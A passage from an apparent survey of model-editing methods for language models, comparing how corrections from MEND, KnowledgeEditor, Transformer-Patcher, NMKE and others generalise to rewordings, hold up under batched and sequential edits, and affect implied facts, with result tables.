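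These figures show that the corrections spread, but the paper describes no check that the second image belongs to the new class. If the network mistakes a photograph of a bird for a plane, the most similar image may well show a plane, and calling that a bird would be a new mistake. The low drawdown does not rule this out, since one wrong neighbour among 50,000 images adds only 0.002 points. The paper also gives no rate for the network before the edit or for a network without Editable Training, so it is unclear how many of the second images changed class.

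The 2024 test set for vision Transformers avoids the problem by grouping photographs that are misclassified in the same way, so that all the images in a group need the same correction.

Similar questions can mislead in the same way. Mitchell and colleagues used MEND to teach a small T5 model that Andrés Manuel López Obrador was president of Mexico. The edited model also named him as vice president. A test that assumed both questions had the same answer because they were similar would have counted this error as a success.

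### Rewordings of a corrected fact

Paraphrases avoid most of this uncertainty, since two wordings of one question have the same answer. Zhu and colleagues tested every changed fact in a new wording where they had one, so their accuracy on changed facts also measures generality. However, it does not distinguish facts the model failed to learn from facts it learned in only one wording.

De Cao and colleagues measured the two separately. They produced paraphrases by back-translation, which translates a sentence into another language and back again, and for question answering they also had paraphrases written by people. The table gives the share of paraphrases for which the edited model gave the new answer:

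| Editor | Fact-checking, generated | Question answering, generated | Question answering, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, first layer | 42.24% | 89.86% | 93.59% |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 95.58% | 97.77% | 98.84% |
| Learned editor, $\ell_2$ constraint | 99.01% | 97.16% | 99.24% |
| KnowledgeEditor | 82.69% | 86.50% | 92.06% |
| KnowledgeEditor, trained with paraphrases | 95.25% | 91.20% | 94.53% |

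A high score here can also mean the edit changed nearly everything. The learned editor with the norm constraint did best on two of the three sets, yet it kept less than half of the model's other predictions. In fact-checking, by contrast, fine-tuning the first layer had few side effects, but its corrections transferred poorly to rewordings.

Training with paraphrases gave KnowledgeEditor its best balance in fact-checking. It cut failures on reworded claims by almost three quarters, while the model kept 98.55 percent of its other predictions. The editor needs paraphrases only during its own training, so a user who requests a correction does not have to supply any.

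All the editors did better on the human paraphrases than on the generated ones. De Cao and colleagues suspect that back-translation sometimes changes the meaning or produces clumsy sentences. Back-translation also produced the paraphrases used in training, so part of the gain from training on them may come from learning its style. In question answering, this training added 4.7 points on generated paraphrases but only 2.5 on human ones.

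Mitchell and colleagues also used back-translation for questions. For text generation, they made an "equivalent" input by cutting up to half of the passage from its beginning, which is probably an easier test than a paraphrase. In one of their examples, a T5 model correctly answered which firm was behind the Burj Khalifa's design after an edit naming the building's architects. But it still gave its old answer, Jumeirah Group, to the unusually worded question "What firm did the Burj Khalifa?"

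### Several corrections at once

Corrections can interfere with one another even when each works alone. In the toy classifier with weights (1, −1), suppose the input (2, 1) should move from class A to class B, and the input (1, 2) from B to A. A gradient step of size 0.25 makes either correction on its own. But if the editor computes both changes from the original weights and adds them, the weights become (0.75, −0.75), and both inputs stay in their old classes.

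MEND combines simultaneous edits by adding up their separately computed weight changes. Mitchell and colleagues compared it with their re-implementation of Editable Training on a BART question-answering model. They trained both methods with as many simultaneous edits as they used in testing.

| Edits at once | Editable Training: edit success | MEND: edit success | Editable Training: accuracy lost elsewhere | MEND: accuracy lost elsewhere |
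|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | under 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.7 points | 0.5 points |
| 25 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.5 points | 1.1 points |
| 75 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.5 points | 1.1 points |
| 125 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.6 points | 1.2 points |

The preprint's text gives MEND's success rate at 25 edits as 96 percent, with less than 1 percent of accuracy lost, which contradicts the preprint's table. The table is probably more reliable, because the text's other success rates match it.

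Editable Training was slightly ahead with a single edit but failed on most requests with 25. This may be partly because the re-implementation took only one gradient step, whereas the original editor could have continued until the corrections worked.

Constrained fine-tuning also suffered as the number of changes grew. Zhu and colleagues changed between 32 and 2,048 facts together, and their plots show performance falling, with the unchanged facts losing more than the changed ones. They give exact figures for two of these sizes in the fine-tuned BERT-Base, which had answered 50.50 percent of all questions correctly before the edits:

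| Facts changed | Block trained | Changed facts | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Last | 77.84% | 43.40% |
| 512 | Last | 69.86% | 14.71% |
| 512 | First | 72.85% | 21.06% |

Even with the better block, the model learned about 370 new answers and lost about 9,900 correct ones after trying to change 512 facts. Mixing in sentences about unchanged facts did not help in the first block, where accuracy on the unchanged facts was 18.51 percent.

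Zhu and colleagues blame the limited capacity of a single block. Using the plain average of the two accuracies to choose the bound on the weights probably contributed too.

### One correction after another

In practice, users report mistakes over time, and each edit starts from a model that earlier edits have altered. If the toy editor corrects (2, 1) first and then (1, 2), the second correction succeeds after two steps, but (2, 1) returns to class A with a score of 1.75, further from the right answer than before any edit. If the editor keeps alternating between the two inputs, it finds weights that satisfy both corrections, (−0.25, 0.25), in the fourth round. Repeated passes through all the facts gave ordinary fine-tuning the same advantage in 2025.

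Sinitsin and colleagues tested a series of edits on the hard photographs. They concluded that their prepared network could handle repeated edits, although its training had included only single edits. They present the result as a curve without exact figures.

*Transformer-Patcher* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) made such a series the standard task and called it sequential model editing. A language model answers a stream of questions, and the editor must correct each mistake before the next question. The model actually made these mistakes, so the requested answers are true.

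Their own editor adds one neuron to the last feed-forward layer for each mistake, or for each wrong token if the model writes out its answer. All the original weights stay fixed. For an input vector $q$, the new output of the layer is

$$\mathrm{FFN}_p(q) = \mathrm{FFN}(q) + a_p v_p, \qquad a_p = \mathrm{Act}(q \cdot k_p + b_p)$$

The key $k_p$ and the bias $b_p$ determine which inputs activate the neuron, which then adds the value $v_p$ to the output. Training makes the neuron activate on the input the model got wrong and produce the right answer. Another term, the memory loss, keeps the neuron from firing on activations stored from up to 40,000 other inputs. The extra hidden unit that protected (1.5, 1) in the toy classifier worked on the same principle.

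Huang and colleagues ran 20 separate streams, in which the original question-answering model, a BART, made about 139 mistakes each on average:

| Editor | Corrections that worked at the time | Success on rewordings | Corrections still in place at the end | Share of test accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100% | 68% | 43% | 91.0% |
| KnowledgeEditor | 9% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
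| MEND | 41% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| SERAC variant | 100% | 90% | 98% | 90.1% |
| Transformer-Patcher | 100% | 82% | 99% | 99.6% |

KnowledgeEditor and MEND, which had done well on single edits, broke the model when they made a series of corrections. Both are trained to edit the original weights, so their edits stop working as the weights move away from that starting point. Retraining the editor would take hours after each correction. Fine-tuning doesn't depend on the original weights in this way, but it overwrote more than half of its own corrections.

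Transformer-Patcher needed its memory loss to keep the new neurons from responding to many other inputs. Without it, success on rewordings rose to 94 percent, but only 21 percent of the corrections lasted to the end, and the model kept 15.4 percent of its test accuracy.

A longer run combined the streams into one. The original model would have made 2,766 mistakes on it, but Transformer-Patcher needed only 2,308 corrections, so earlier corrections had prevented some later mistakes. This comparison is a useful measure of generality because it needs no artificial paraphrases. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty required 2,821 corrections and the SERAC variant 3,558, so these editors created more mistakes than they prevented. At the end of the run, 97 percent of Transformer-Patcher's corrections were still in place, and the model had kept 94.8 percent of its test accuracy and grown by 4.5 percent.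 Huang and colleagues suggest periodically fine-tuning the original model on the collected mistakes and then removing the added neurons.

### Thousands of edits to a larger model

*Edit Less, Achieve More* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) edited the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 one fact at a time. Its method, NMKE, computes a weight change much as AlphaEdit does but applies it only to selected neurons. NMKE amplifies each neuron's contribution and measures how much the probability of the target word rises. It then selects neurons that raise this probability on many prompts and neurons that raise it strongly on at least one. How many it selects depends on how evenly the contributions are spread.

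The table gives the success rate on all the zsRE facts edited so far:

| Editor | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | – |
| MEMIT | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | – |
| AlphaEdit | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| NMKE | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

MEMIT failed after 100 edits in this test, although it had earlier inserted 10,000 facts together into GPT-J. The two tests used different models, but the main reason is probably that MEMIT was designed to solve for many facts in one calculation. In this test it made a separate change for each fact, and errors accumulated.

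NMKE slowed the decline but did not stop it. Its locality score on zsRE fell from 0.95 after ten edits to 0.71 after 2,000 and 0.59 after 5,000. On CounterFact, locality was only 0.38 after 2,000 edits, although 98 percent of the corrections still worked. General ability also declined, with the edited model solving 64 percent of a set of school mathematics problems after 3,000 zsRE edits and 40 percent after 5,000.

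The choice of model affects the ranking too. After 2,000 edits, AlphaEdit still had a success rate of 0.89 on GPT-2 XL and 0.92 on Qwen2.5, close to NMKE's 0.90 and 0.96. In the comparison with LocFT-BF, AlphaEdit showed the reverse pattern, doing far better on Llama 3 than on Qwen2.5. That test was harder, which may explain some of the difference. But because two careful comparisons gave opposite results about which model AlphaEdit ruins, a single figure for how many edits an editor can withstand means little without the model, the settings and the scoring rule.

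Editors that leave the original weights alone have gone further, up to 50,000 corrections in the case of HoReN.

### Facts that follow from a correction

A model that learns a new fact should also change its answers to questions that depend on it. In 2020, Zhu and colleagues left to future work the question of how changed facts would affect multi-hop inference, which combines several facts to reach an answer. Mitchell and colleagues gave an example that paraphrase tests do not cover. If a model is edited to name Boris Johnson as prime minister, it should no longer call him a private citizen.

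In later tests, editors that change the weights have mostly done poorly on questions whose answers are implied by a correction. Even PropMEND, which trains on such questions, got most of them wrong on RippleEdit. SERAC did much better on its own test, but that test mixed implied questions with others that the correction should affect. SERAC's second model can also take the correction as input when it answers.

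The problem remains open for editing thousands of facts. Liu and colleagues leave it to future work. In their example, changing a company's chief executive should also change the model's count of how many chief executives the company has had. They cite other recent editors that track such dependencies with knowledge graphs, which store facts as linked entries.

These tests are harder to design when the replacement fact is false. If a model is edited to place Le Guin's birth in Addis Ababa, her country of birth must become Ethiopia, but the test designer has to decide whether her nationality and first language should also change. Real corrections leave less to decide because the answers to the follow-up questions are already known.
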